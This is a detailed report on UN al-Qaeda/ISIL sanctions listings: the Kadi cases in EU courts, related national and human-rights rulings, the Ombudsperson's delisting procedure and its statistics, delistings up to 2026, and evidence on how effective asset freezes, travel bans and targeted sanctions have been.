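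Again, the victory changed nothing in practice. Under the EU courts' rules, the annulment of a regulation takes effect only after the appeal deadline has passed or any appeal has failed. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom all appealed.

### 2012: the UN takes him off the list

Meanwhile, Kadi had also applied for delisting through the Ombudsperson, the independent reviewer whose office the Security Council had created in 2009. On 5 October 2012 the Committee removed him from its list after considering the Ombudsperson's report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012), which spells his name differently. The Committee's chairman told the Associated Press that the Ombudsperson had recommended removal (*UN removes Saudi businessman from blacklist*, 2012). The European Commission (2012)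 then deleted his entry from the EU's list.

The court heard the three appeals eleven days after the UN's decision. They still mattered, because delisting ends a freeze only from that point on. A judgment annulling the regulation would treat the listing as though it had never existed, and the court thought this could restore a person's reputation or serve as a form of compensation. The appeals also mattered to governments beyond Kadi's own case, and thirteen other member states supported them.

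### 2013: who has to prove what

The appellants wanted judges to step in only where the EU had made a manifest error. They argued that states had given the evidence to the Committee in confidence, and that the EU often could not get it.

In July 2013 the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeals, although it disagreed with part of the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had treated the failure to disclose evidence as a breach of Kadi's rights in itself. The higher court held that the EU does not breach anyone's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence it does not have. But the EU still has to prove its case, and it may lose if it can't get the evidence.

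The test covers what the EU does before any lawsuit. When the EU lists someone because the Committee has done so, it must at least give that person the Committee's summary of reasons and let him respond. It can do this after a first listing, but must do it before deciding whether to keep a name already on the list. Officials must then examine the response carefully and impartially. If it raises doubts, they must consider asking the Committee, and through it the state that proposed the name, for more information.

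If the person sues, the EU authority must prove its reasons for listing him. The judges check whether the alleged facts are true and may ask the authority for evidence. The authority has to produce only enough to support the reasons it relies on, not the whole file. If it produces nothing, the judges decide based on the summary, the person's answers and evidence, and the authority's reply. They disregard any reason that this material does not support.

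A reason also has to be specific enough for the person to answer it. The court asked for "individual, specific and concrete reasons". In assessing the allegations against Kadi, it looked for details such as the name of the organisation or people involved, the approximate date, what the listed person did, and how this was connected to al-Qaeda. A suspicion is an acceptable reason if the authority can show that it is justified.

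The authority cannot use secrecy as a reason to keep evidence from the judges. It can ask them not to pass the evidence on to the listed person, and the judges then decide whether security or foreign relations require this. If not, the authority can either disclose the evidence or do without it. If so, the judges can look at the evidence themselves and consider giving the person a summary. They must also ask how far his inability to comment weakens the evidence. For example, an informant's secret statement might deserve less weight because the listed person could not point out that the informant owed him money.

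Finally, the EU needed only one reason from the summary to defend a listing, as long as that reason was specific, supported by evidence and sufficient on its own. The court based this on the preventive nature of the freeze, which is meant to stop money from reaching a terrorist group. One proven channel may be enough to show that risk. A criminal sentence, by contrast, depends on how much the defendant has done, so it matters a great deal if four charges out of five fail.

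### The five allegations

The Committee's summary contained five allegations that the court examined separately.

Kadi had helped to found a charity called the Muwafaq Foundation. According to the summary, it had operated under the umbrella of Makhtab al-Khidamat, an organisation that bin Laden co-founded and that preceded al-Qaeda, and it had joined al-Qaeda in June 2001. Kadi agreed that he was a founding trustee and had taken part in strategic decisions. He said that the foundation did famine relief, mainly in Sudan, and that it had ceased operating by 1998 at the latest, and he supplied documents to support the date. The Commission answered that an organisation with no activities could still exist in law and could still have joined al-Qaeda. That was possible, but the court pointed out that nobody had produced any evidence linking the foundation to Makhtab al-Khidamat or al-Qaeda, and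 without such a link Kadi's role in it proved nothing against him.

The summary also stated that in 1992 Kadi had hired Shafiq al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices, on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, an al-Qaeda financier. Al-Ayadi was allegedly working under agreements with bin Laden at the time. Kadi admitted hiring him, but said the European work was helping refugees from the Balkan wars, that he had no reason in 1992 to suspect either man, and that the UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. The Commission argued that the three belonged to one network, whatever Kadi had known. This allegation came closest to succeeding. The court thought it might have justified listing Kadi in 2002, but that the 1992 hiring alone could not justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

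The court did not say how old evidence can be before it no longer supports a listing, or whether a facilitator must have known whom he was helping. If the hiring might have been enough in 2002 despite Kadi's denial, perhaps a first listing did not require such knowledge, but the judges did not say so directly.

A third allegation was that the Muwafaq Foundation had supported a battalion of foreign fighters in Bosnia. It rested on one statement, which Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of an Egyptian militant group, had reportedly made in 1995. According to the summary, the foundation had also helped to smuggle arms from Albania. Kadi said that he had never heard of Kassem and that, as far as he knew, the foundation had never given such support. The Commission called Kassem's statement partial corroboration, but the court had no material from which to judge its accuracy or how much weight it deserved.

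Another reason given for listing Kadi was his shareholding in Depositna Banka, a bank in Sarajevo. Al-Ayadi had held the shares as Kadi's nominee, and planning sessions for an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia "may have" taken place at the bank. The General Court had found this too vague, but the higher court accepted it as specific enough because it identified the bank and the plot. Kadi replied that he had invested for commercial reasons after the war and that local law required a Bosnian nominee. Auditors, in reports covering 1999 to 2002, and an analyst reporting to a Swiss magistrate had found no sign that the bank financed terrorism. The Saudi authorities had never questioned Kadi about the supposed plot. The EU produced no evidence that the sessions had taken place, so this allegation failed too.

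Only the last allegation failed for vagueness. The summary claimed that Kadi owned several firms in Albania that had passed money to extremists or employed them, and that bin Laden had provided working capital for four or five of these firms. It did not name the firms or the extremists, and it gave no dates. Kadi could hardly have rebutted the allegation without accounting for every company he had ever owned. If true, it would have been among the most serious, because it described money moving in both directions between him and al-Qaeda's circle.

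The court found that the EU had not substantiated any reason sufficient to keep Kadi on its list, but it did not find that he was innocent. The United States may have had better evidence that it was unwilling to share, or little more than the summary. Nobody outside the governments concerned could tell, which is the difficulty with freezing assets on undisclosed intelligence.

### Did the courts undercut the UN Charter?

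Many governments objected that a regional court should not second-guess the Security Council. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts obligations under the Charter above those under any other treaty, including the treaties that created the EU. If an EU court annuls a freeze while the Committee still lists the person, member states must either disobey their own court or breach the Charter. The EU Council told the court in the 2013 appeal that this put them in an impossible position. It also warned that sanctions lose their effect if they do not apply everywhere at once. That concern is hard to dismiss, because someone whose assets are unfrozen in only one region can bank there.

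In 2008, the European Court of Justice reviewed the EU's regulation but not the Security Council resolution it implemented. The court reasoned that annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's priority in international law, and that the UN Charter leaves each member free to choose how to carry out the Council's decisions. It also distinguished cases in which the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, had declined to review operations conducted under the UN's authority. It considered those operations acts of the UN, whereas the freeze on Kadi was an act of the EU.

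This is formally sound but less convincing as an account of what the judges were doing. The regulation reproduced the Committee's decision name by name, and by 2013 the court was deciding whether the Committee's reasons were true. The General Court had admitted in 2010 that its review "indirectly" concerned the Committee's assessments. According to *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P*, a case note in the journal *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*, the 2008 judgment placed EU fundamental rights above the UN Charter, and within the EU it plainly had that effect.

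The better defence of the courts' review is that someone had to check the listings. The lower court's approach in 2005 followed Article 103 of the UN Charter, but it let the fifteen governments on the Security Council freeze a man's property indefinitely on evidence that no judge anywhere had seen. The Charter also requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights.

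The EU relisted Kadi before the first annulment took effect, and the UN removed him from its list before the second did. The EU therefore never had to release his money while the Committee still wanted it frozen.

### Other courts and human rights bodies

Judges elsewhere faced the same problem, and most avoided a direct clash with the Security Council by reviewing their own governments' actions.

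Belgium proposed a Belgian couple for the 1267 list before finishing its criminal investigation of them. The investigation led to no charges, but Belgium could not remove them from the list unless the other governments agreed. In *Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium*, decided in October 2008, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, still held Belgium responsible for violating the couple's freedom of movement and unlawfully attacking their reputation. It said Belgium had to do all it could to have their names removed.

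In 2009 the Federal Court of Canada heard the case of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen who was living in the Canadian embassy in Sudan because Canada would not give him a passport to fly home. The government relied partly on the UN travel ban. The court held that the ban did not stop a citizen from returning to his own country, found that the government had breached his constitutional right to enter Canada, and ordered it to bring him back.

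In January 2010, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Ahmed* against two government orders. It struck down one that froze the assets of terrorism suspects and part of another that automatically froze the assets of anyone on the 1267 list. The government had made both under a 1946 act that let it take steps to carry out Security Council decisions. The court held that the act's general wording did not authorise ministers to override basic rights, including access to a court. Parliament could override them if it used clear language, and in February it passed emergency legislation to restore the freezes on the suspects.

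The European Court of Human Rights took up the travel ban in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012). Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Harmonisation of divergent international law obligations* explains that he could not leave without crossing Swiss territory, which Switzerland would not let him do. Monckton Chambers' *Implementation of UN Sanctions must respect human rights* (2012) reports that he spent nearly seven years there without facing specific allegations or getting a hearing. Swiss prosecutors had closed their investigation of him in 2005, but Switzerland did not tell the Committee until 2009. The court unanimously found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy.

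The European Court of Human Rights avoided ruling on Article 103 by finding that Switzerland had some room for manoeuvre in applying the ban and should have used it. Three of the judges agreed with the result but had "considerable doubts" about this reasoning (*Joint Concurring Opinion of Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska*, 2012). Their doubts are understandable, because the more firmly the Security Council words a resolution, the harder it is to find room for manoeuvre in it.

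*Al-Dulimi*, in 2016, extended this approach. The case arose from the UN's Iraq sanctions, under which Switzerland intended to confiscate assets linked to a man on the UN's list of former Iraqi officials. The Swiss courts had checked only that his name was on the list. The European Court of Human Rights held that this breached his right to a fair hearing. It reasoned that nothing in the UN resolutions explicitly prevented the Swiss courts from examining the measures, so they should at least have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary. A judge who disagreed thought that this reasoning had been arguable in Nada's case, but that here it went "beyond what is acceptable". The Court's standard is lower than the one in Kadi's case, because a court can rule out arbitrariness without finding the allegations proved.

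### Listing a supplier on intelligence that cannot be shared

If an ally's intelligence service learned that a company rents servers to a terrorist group, or to a rogue AI agent, and told the EU, then under the Kadi judgments the EU could freeze the company's assets first and explain afterwards. It would then have to tell the company which customer prompted the freeze, what the company supplied and roughly when. It could withhold an intercepted message or an informant's name if a judge agreed that disclosure would do harm, but it would have to let the judge see the material.

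A listing is hard to defend in court if it rests on intelligence that the ally won't let even a judge see. The EU can still list the company, and the listing will stand if the company does not sue or offers no convincing answer. But if the company denies the allegations in detail, as Kadi did, the EU will need evidence for at least one reason that is enough on its own to justify the listing. That evidence could come from elsewhere, such as payment records or the company's own correspondence. A government that proposes a UN listing therefore has a practical reason to decide beforehand what it could show a European court. The Security Council already asks the proposing government to identify which parts of its case the Committee may release.

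The evidence also has to be reasonably recent. This could be a particular problem with suppliers, because a company can stop dealing with a customer in a day. If the company closed the account years ago and the EU has no newer evidence, it can argue that the evidence is too old, as Kadi successfully did about the 1992 hiring.

These requirements also matter for lists the EU draws up without the UN. In a 2006 judgment on one such list, the lower EU court had already required the information behind a listing to be accurate, reliable and consistent, and refused to let secrecy prevent a judge from checking it. A government may find a listing easier to defend outside Europe. Kadi sued in Washington in 2009 to get off the separate US list, and in March 2012 a federal judge upheld that listing under a standard much more deferential to the Treasury. Seven months later the Committee, of which the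 United States is a permanent member, took him off the UN's list.

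## 2006–2026: The Ombudsperson and other ways off the list

When the Committee listed Yassin Kadi in 2001, he could only ask a government to argue for his removal. The Security Council first tried to give listed people another way off the UN's list in 2006, but the result satisfied hardly anyone. Under pressure from critical governments and from Kadi's own court victory in 2008, the Council created a new route, and he came off the list that way in 2012.

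### The Focal Point of 2006

Resolution 1730, adopted on 19 December 2006, set up the Focal Point for De-listing, an office in the UN Secretariat to which listed people could write directly. It forwarded each request to the state that had proposed the listing and to the person's countries of nationality and residence. These governments had three months to respond. If one of them recommended removal, the Committee put the case on its agenda. If none replied, any Committee member could recommend removal within another month, and if no member did, the request failed.

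The Focal Point did not investigate requests or form its own view of them. The government that had accused the petitioner was among the first to comment, and the Committee could still remove a name only by unanimous agreement. Silence from members counted against the petitioner, although it helped a state that was proposing a listing.

Few people applied to the Focal Point. The United Nations (2024) counts 25 requests under the 1267 regime, which had 487 names on its list in December 2006. The procedure also did not satisfy the European Court of Justice in its 2008 Kadi judgment.

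On 17 December 2009, fifteen months after that judgment, the Council adopted resolution 1904 and replaced the Focal Point, for this list only, with an Ombudsperson. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in July 2010. At first she could gather information and present the arguments to the Committee but not recommend an outcome, and one member's objection could still keep a name on the list. Resolution 1989 changed both rules in June 2011.

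### How a petition proceeds

A petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson to explain why the listing criteria do not apply to him. He does not need a lawyer, although more than half of petitioners have had one. If the Ombudsperson has already dealt with a petition from him, a new one must contain additional information. Once the Ombudsperson accepts a petition, it goes to the Committee and the timetable starts.

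The first stage, information gathering, lasts four months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it by two. The Ombudsperson asks the Committee's members, the designating state, the petitioner's home country and other relevant states for information and the underlying documents. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, sent 37 such requests in the six months to March 2024. He received 21 replies that contained information, while eight states had none to share and 18 had yet to answer in pending cases (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*). Some designating states sent detailed material, and others only said whether they wanted the name to stay on the list.

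The next stage is a dialogue with the petitioner, which lasts two months and can be extended by two more. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner and usually travels to interview him and meet the local authorities. Malanjum considers these meetings essential for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. In one recent case, though, he could not contact the petitioner safely, so he spoke to a relative and the petitioner's lawyer instead.

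The Ombudsperson then analyses the information in a comprehensive report and recommends that the Committee keep or remove the name. Since resolution 2734 in 2024, states that supplied information have received the report as soon as the Committee does, even if they are not members of it. The Ombudsperson presents the report to the Committee in person and answers questions.

### The question the Ombudsperson has to answer

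The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. In Kadi's case, the EU courts instead reviewed a decision that EU officials had made in 2008.

*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024) explains that the Ombudsperson does not review the original decision to list someone or make assumptions about what information the Committee had at the time. He relies on what he gathers during the petition. A national court's verdict can be relevant but does not bind him, because the court may have decided a different question under a different standard.

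Malanjum sometimes finds that the old material never showed a link to al-Qaeda or ISIL. He says this is to be expected, since nobody heard the petitioner's side before the listing. Once the petitioner has given his account, states that want to keep him on the list should provide more than the Committee's published summary, or at least explain why that summary is still valid.

Because the test is about the present, people can also get off the list by changing what they do. Resolution 1390 did not provide for this. A financier now has a reason to cut his ties with al-Qaeda, because he can present evidence that he has done so to someone who will weigh it. The incentive is probably strongest for a facilitator whose only link to the group was commercial. Someone with a long personal history in al-Qaeda will find it harder to show that he has left.

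### How the Committee decides

Resolution 1989 reversed the voting rule for cases in which the Ombudsperson recommends removal. The sanctions on the petitioner now end after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the Committee agree to keep them. A member that wants to keep the sanctions but can't get the others to agree can have the question referred to the Security Council. A permanent member might still be able to use its veto there to keep a name on the list, but it would have to do so openly.

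If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays, unless a Committee member proposes removal and all the others agree.

The dates of five recent cases show the effect. They come from the two reports by Malanjum already cited and the next one, Malanjum (2025), *Письмо Омбудсмена от 28 марта 2025 года на имя Председателя Совета Безопасности* (the Russian version). The names of unsuccessful petitioners are confidential.

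| Case | Petition sent to Committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Kept, 5 July 2024 |
| 107 (Yassine Chekkouri) | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 21 June 2024 | Removed, 23 August 2024 |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Kept, 7 October 2024 |
| 109 (Lionel Dumont) | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | Removed, 21 February 2025 |
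| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Kept, 7 March 2025 |

The three refusals came on the day of the presentation, and the two removals came about two months later, when the waiting period ended. Each case took between twelve and fourteen months in all. A person can perhaps get by for that long on the exemptions for food and rent, but a company that can't pay its staff or suppliers may close before it is removed from the list.

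### 72 petitions granted, 33 refused

By March 2024, the Committee had decided 100 cases that completed the full process, granting 70 requests and refusing 30. By 28 March 2025, it had granted 72 and refused 33, out of 112 petitions the Ombudsperson's office had accepted since its creation. The successful petitions took 67 individuals and 28 entities off the list. Another four people came off while the Ombudsperson was still working on their cases.

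The people who petition are not a random sample of the people on the list, so these results don't show that about 70 per cent of the list was wrong. Someone with a good answer to the allegations has a strong reason to apply, while a fighter in hiding is unlikely to petition because a UN official would interview him. The list has also included many dead men, who cannot petition.

Suppose a list has 300 names, and the case against 60 of them is too weak to justify keeping them. Suppose also that 30 of those 60 petition the Ombudsperson, as do 12 of the other 240. If every petition is decided correctly, 30 of the 42 petitioners will come off the list. That is a success rate of 71 per cent, on a list where 20 per cent of the entries were unjustified. These numbers are invented, and the same success rate could come from a list with a much smaller or much larger share of unjustified entries.

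A successful petition also does not prove that the original listing was a mistake, since the petitioner may have changed since being listed. The figures count petitions rather than people, so someone who fails, reapplies with new information and succeeds is counted once as a failure and once as a success.

We also can't assume that people who never petition belong on the list. Malanjum found that many listed people did not know about the procedure, and thought this might explain why so few applied. By August 2017, seven years after the office opened, there had been 79 petitions, or about eleven a year (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017). Over the next seven and a half years, the average was a little over four a year. The rate may have fallen because most people with strong cases had already applied, but Malanjum's efforts to publicise the office in South-East Asia suggest that he did not think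 so.

The record shows that the Committee kept many names on its list that it could not justify once someone independent asked for its reasons. The 95 individuals and entities removed through the Ombudsperson are a lot for a list that had 345 names in September 2018, even though many of the 95 had already been removed by then.

Companies and charities have rarely used the procedure. Individuals alone brought 104 of the 112 petitions, entities alone brought six, and two were joint. Since 28 entities came off the list through at most eight petitions, some petitions must have covered groups of related firms.

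### Secret evidence, short contracts and unpaid travel

The Ombudsperson cannot make a state produce its evidence. By March 2025 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified material, and one ad hoc arrangement. A government that withholds evidence risks losing the listing, because the Ombudsperson can weigh only what she or he has been given. This puts some pressure on designating states to share evidence. The EU courts' rules create similar pressure, but a judge there also has the authority to ask for the file.

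A petitioner may lose because of information he never sees. Resolution 2734 improved this somewhat by giving him the comprehensive report, with the security-sensitive parts blacked out, instead of a summary. But he gets it after the decision, when it is mainly useful for a second attempt.

The Ombudsperson's reports are confidential, so lawyers have no published decisions to show them how much contact with a listed group is too much, or how long ago it must have ended. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people whom the Committee has removed from the list. He also recognised that states might tell the Ombudsperson less if they expected the information to be published.

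The office's own position is weak. It has never been a separate UN entity, and the Ombudsperson works as a consultant with no control over the office's spending. Malanjum wrote that the arrangements protecting his staff's independence were informal and relied on the goodwill of current officials. In remarks to the Committee, published by the Office of the Ombudsperson (2023), he said that nobody had ever approached him about how to decide a case. But he worried that the arrangements made the office look less independent than it was, and that this could in time affect its actual independence.

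The UN's cash shortage has made things worse. During the winter of 2024–25 Malanjum had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness because the Secretariat had no money for the trip. The Committee allowed him two extra months, and the trip eventually went ahead. Translation has also slowed. The Committee receives each report in all six official UN languages, so a delay in translating it keeps the petitioner's assets frozen longer, even if the Ombudsperson has already concluded that the petitioner should come off the list.

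On 4 March 2025 Malanjum gave notice that he would resign from 1 October. He reported that his contract had become less secure, because it depended on budget approval and the UN could not guarantee money for a longer term. He gave notice early so that the Secretariat could find a successor. This was sensible, since the post had stood empty from August 2017 to July 2018, and nobody else can make the recommendation that triggers a removal. He also had to tell the petitioner in his newest case how his departure would affect the case.

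The Ombudsperson's mandate runs only until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024), but the sanctions have no end date. If the Security Council could not agree to renew the mandate, the independent review would lapse and the names would stay on the list.

A UN special rapporteur, an independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, assessed the Ombudsperson's mandate after consulting the Committee, the Ombudsperson and many of the petitioners' lawyers. He described the regime's due process deficits as "inherent". That seems right, because the fifteen governments that decide on a listing also decide whether to end it. But the 2011 voting rule has probably limited their discretion more than any other reform since 2001. Governments that want to keep someone on the list now face the unanimity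 requirement that used to block removals.

### The people on the UN's other lists

The Ombudsperson serves only the ISIL and al-Qaeda list. People on the UN's lists for Libya, South Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo still have to use the Focal Point. So do people on the Taliban list, who lost the right to petition the Ombudsperson when the Council separated their list from the al-Qaeda list in June 2011. The United Nations counted 124 requests to the Focal Point from its creation to March 2024 under all the regimes, including 35 from people on the Liberia list.

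In July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2744, which Malta and the United States had drafted, to strengthen the Focal Point. According to a press release by the United Nations (2024), the Secretary-General was to appoint a new Focal Point within three months, and every sanctions committee except the 1267 Committee had to revise its guidelines. Besides passing on letters, the new Focal Point carries out all the substantive tasks in the revised delisting procedure, which the earlier mandate did not cover, according to a budget report for the United Nations.

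The resolution did not extend the 2011 voting rule to the other lists. Their committees still remove names by consensus, so any one member can block a removal. The Council therefore gives more protection to people it suspects of links to al-Qaeda and ISIL than to those it has listed over civil wars or illegal mining. The most likely explanation is that European courts had annulled asset freezes under the 1267 regime, and the Council risked losing the EU's cooperation with that regime.

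### Ahmed al-Sharaa

People can also come off the list because governments want them off. The 1267 Committee listed Ahmed al-Sharaa in July 2013 as the leader of the Al-Nusrah Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. His group, later called Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the following month he became Syria's interim president.

On 6 November 2025 the Security Council removed Ahmed al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the sanctions list by resolution 2799. Fourteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025) says the United States drafted the text and negotiated it over several weeks. Early versions would also have exempted payments for Syria's reconstruction from the asset freeze. Some members worried that this would imply Syria itself was under the sanctions.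 The United States dropped the exemptions and asked for a quick vote on a much shorter text, possibly because al-Sharaa was due at the White House on 10 November.

China wanted the removal to last for a fixed period, after which the Council could review it. It was also concerned about foreign fighters in Syria, some of whom had reportedly joined the new army. They include members of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, a group on the 1267 list that China regards as terrorist. The United States added some language on foreign fighters but not the time limit.

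China could have blocked an ordinary delisting request in the Committee by objecting, but blocking the delisting in the Council would have required a public veto against the fourteen other members. China abstained, and told the Council that the sponsor had pushed the text forward to serve its own interests.

The members who spoke in favour talked mostly about Syria. The US representative called the vote a "strong political signal" (UN Security Council, 2025). Others spoke of economic recovery and the new government's commitments on terrorism and chemical weapons (United Nations, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025), Removing Syria’s Transitional President, Interior Minister*, 2025). An Ombudsperson would have asked whether there was still a credible basis for linking al-Sharaa to al-Qaeda. He might have done well on that question, since his group had announced its break with al-Qaeda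 in 2016. The Council did not need to answer it, because it had decided that sanctions on Syria's president now did more harm than good.

It makes sense to have this route, because a petition takes a year and no independent reviewer can judge whether a country's reconstruction should wait that long. But it is open only to people whom powerful governments need to deal with. A Kuwaiti fundraiser or a small money-transfer company would normally have to show instead that the allegations no longer hold.

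### Removals in 2026

The Council had taken al-Sharaa off the list but left his group on it. On 27 February 2026, the Committee removed the group too, listed as the Al-Nusrah Front, along with its alias HTS. Arab News' *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions* reports that the members agreed by consensus, after a request from the new Syrian authorities, led by al-Sharaa, the group's former commander.

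On 21 May the Committee next removed seven men, nearly all of them Pakistani, for a more mundane reason. Its own entries recorded six of them as dead or reportedly dead, some for a long time. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) includes Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda facilitator and courier reportedly killed by a drone in October 2012, seven months after the Committee listed him. He stayed on the list for more than thirteen years after his reported death, so banks had to keep screening customers against his name, and he still counted towards the list's length.

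On 24 October 2026 the Committee removed three more men from the list. One was Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti who had raised funds for the Al-Nusrah Front. The other two, Bassam al-Hasri and Iyad Khalil, had been its leaders in southern and coastal Syria. The press release, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), attributes the removals to a request from the designating state under paragraph 75 of resolution 2734, a route that does not go through the Ombudsperson.

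A request to remove a name from the list is more likely to succeed if it comes from the state that proposed the listing than from another government. Since 2011 the Committee has had to be unanimous to reject a designating state's request, as it must be to reject a recommendation from the Ombudsperson. The state that made the accusation can therefore usually withdraw it, which was not the case when Belgium tried to get the Sayadi couple off the list.

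The press release does not name the state or give its reasons. All three entries describe the Al-Nusrah Front as "formerly listed", so the most likely reason is that the men's listings made little sense once the group they had served was no longer sanctioned. If so, al-Ajmi was removed because governments changed their view of the group he supplied. A supplier's place on the list can depend on diplomacy, regardless of his own conduct.

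## 2001–2026: What listing did to al-Qaeda, ISIL and their suppliers of money

The Security Council has put far more work into how names enter and leave the 1267 list than into studying what a listing does. Wachtel writes that the Council never comprehensively assessed the sanctions and more or less took their impact for granted. In February 2022 the Monitoring Team, the Committee's panel of experts, delivered a report on the effectiveness of the asset freeze, but the Council had set no clear objectives for judging the freeze. The remaining evidence consists of running totals of frozen money, states' reports about themselves, an academic database, and the case of the payment company Al Barakaat, which American investigators examined in unusual depth.

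### The money that states froze

UN News (2002) reported that by the end of March 2002, 144 countries had orders in place to block terrorist funds and had frozen $103.8 million since 11 September. The UN Monitoring Group (2002), a forerunner of the Monitoring Team, put the initial total at about $112 million. States froze only about $10 million more after resolution 1390 in January 2002. Officials told the group that the remaining money was very hard to identify. Many entries on the list had too little detail to distinguish a person from others with the same name, and courts wanted strong evidence before they approved a freeze.

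Later totals were not much higher. The security news site OODA Loop reported that Juan Zarate, a US Treasury official, put the total at $147 million when the list had 435 names. The site attributed this money to all 435 people and groups, which is hard to believe. The UN Monitoring Team's *First report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2004) found that only 34 states had reported freezing anything, and that only 19 had recorded anyone associated with al-Qaeda inside their borders. Some of the 34 did not say what they had frozen, what it was worth or who owned it. The amounts still seem to be small. Between 2011 and 2021 the Committee received an average of four requests a year to release frozen money for living costs and other exempt purposes, and the Monitoring Team inferred that there was little money to release.

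These totals are a poor measure of listing's effect. A low total could mean that states failed to find al-Qaeda's money, or that the threat of a freeze had driven the money out of the banks. Resolution 1267 gave the Taliban a month's notice in 1999, and both the Taliban and al-Qaeda used that month to move funds from British and German banks to Afghanistan, according to the 9/11 Commission staff's *Al-Barakaat Case Study*. That money escaped the sanctions and never appeared in any total of frozen assets, but it was harder to spend in Europe afterwards.

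Attacks are also cheap. Another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* estimates that the 1998 embassy bombings cost about $10,000 and the attacks of 11 September $400,000 to $500,000. An organisation that lost $112 million but kept half a million could still have paid for the 11 September attacks. Losing income probably matters more for standing expenses, such as training camps and fighters' pay, but the frozen sums don't show whether al-Qaeda had to cut this spending.

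Zarate claimed only that it had become "harder, costlier and riskier" for al-Qaeda to raise and move money. That could be true even if the frozen total never grew. But the 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda’s Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* describes many sources of funds before and after 2001, and several ways of moving them, including couriers, banks and hawaladars, who transfer value through informal networks of dealers. Closing one of these routes constrains the group only until it has arranged another.

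Freezing money can also make it harder to use as evidence. The staff of the 9/11 Commission saw particular value in following money to find operatives and sympathisers, which the public seldom hears about, and did not consider choking off funds the most important aim of the US effort. An account that investigators are quietly watching stops producing leads once a government freezes it.

### Travel and weapons

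There is less evidence on movement. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the Monitoring Team reported in 2004 that no state had ever told the UN that it had stopped a listed person at a border or blocked an arms sale to one. A travel ban can work without such reports, because people who know they are listed may stay home. But if hundreds of listed people had tried to travel under their own names, border officers should have caught at least one in more than two years.

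The court cases are better evidence that the travel ban could confine someone. It kept Youssef Nada in an Italian enclave and helped to strand Abousfian Abdelrazik in Sudan. Both men lived openly under their real names and asked governments for permission to travel, so they met more obstacles than a courier with a false passport would have.

Border checks have improved unevenly since then. In 2018 the Monitoring Team noted progress in how states collected and used airline passenger data. It also found that about two thirds of the members of Interpol, the international police organisation, could not reach Interpol's databases from their airports, seaports and land crossings. An officer without that connection has to rely on a national watchlist, which may not include the UN's names. States do not have to report how they apply the travel ban and arms embargo, so Wachtel found even less information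 about them than about the freeze.

### The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's success rates

The most systematic attempt to measure the effects of UN sanctions came from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and policy practitioners. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho (2012) explain in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* that nobody had studied the effects of targeted sanctions comprehensively in the twenty years they had been in use. The Consortium eventually divided 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes. An episode lasts as long as the targets, measures and aims stay roughly the same, so a new episode begins with a change such as the shift from pressing the Taliban to listing names worldwide.

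For each episode, the researchers asked whether the UN was trying to coerce, constrain or signal, or some combination of these. They then judged how far it had achieved each aim and how much the sanctions had contributed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that the success rates mentioned earlier, 10 per cent for coercion and 27 per cent for constraint and signalling, come from this work.

Separating the aims was an improvement. Sanctions are usually judged by whether the target changed its policy, and by that test a sanction that only made al-Qaeda's fundraising more expensive would count as a failure. Separate scores also allow effects on reputation to be counted. In 2012 the Monitoring Team doubted that anyone could enforce an asset freeze in Afghanistan, where fewer than 7 per cent of people had a bank account. Yet it reported that the stigma of the sanctions troubled the Taliban, who kept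 asking for the sanctions to be lifted as a condition for peace.

The two percentages are less certain than they look. The UN hardly ever uses sanctions alone, so coders have to estimate how much of an outcome was due to sanctions rather than diplomacy, troops or other countries' measures. They also have to decide what each Council resolution was meant to achieve, which the resolutions often leave vague. The number of cases is also small. Even if all 63 episodes had aimed at coercion, a 10 per cent success rate would mean about six successes, and judging three episodes differently could move the rate to 5 or 14 per cent.

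Almost any sanction constrains its target a little, so researchers who rate sanctions must decide how much constraint counts as success. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) gives a success rate of about 30 per cent for sanctions in general, but other researchers produced that figure using a different definition of success, so we can't use it to determine whether the UN does worse than individual governments.

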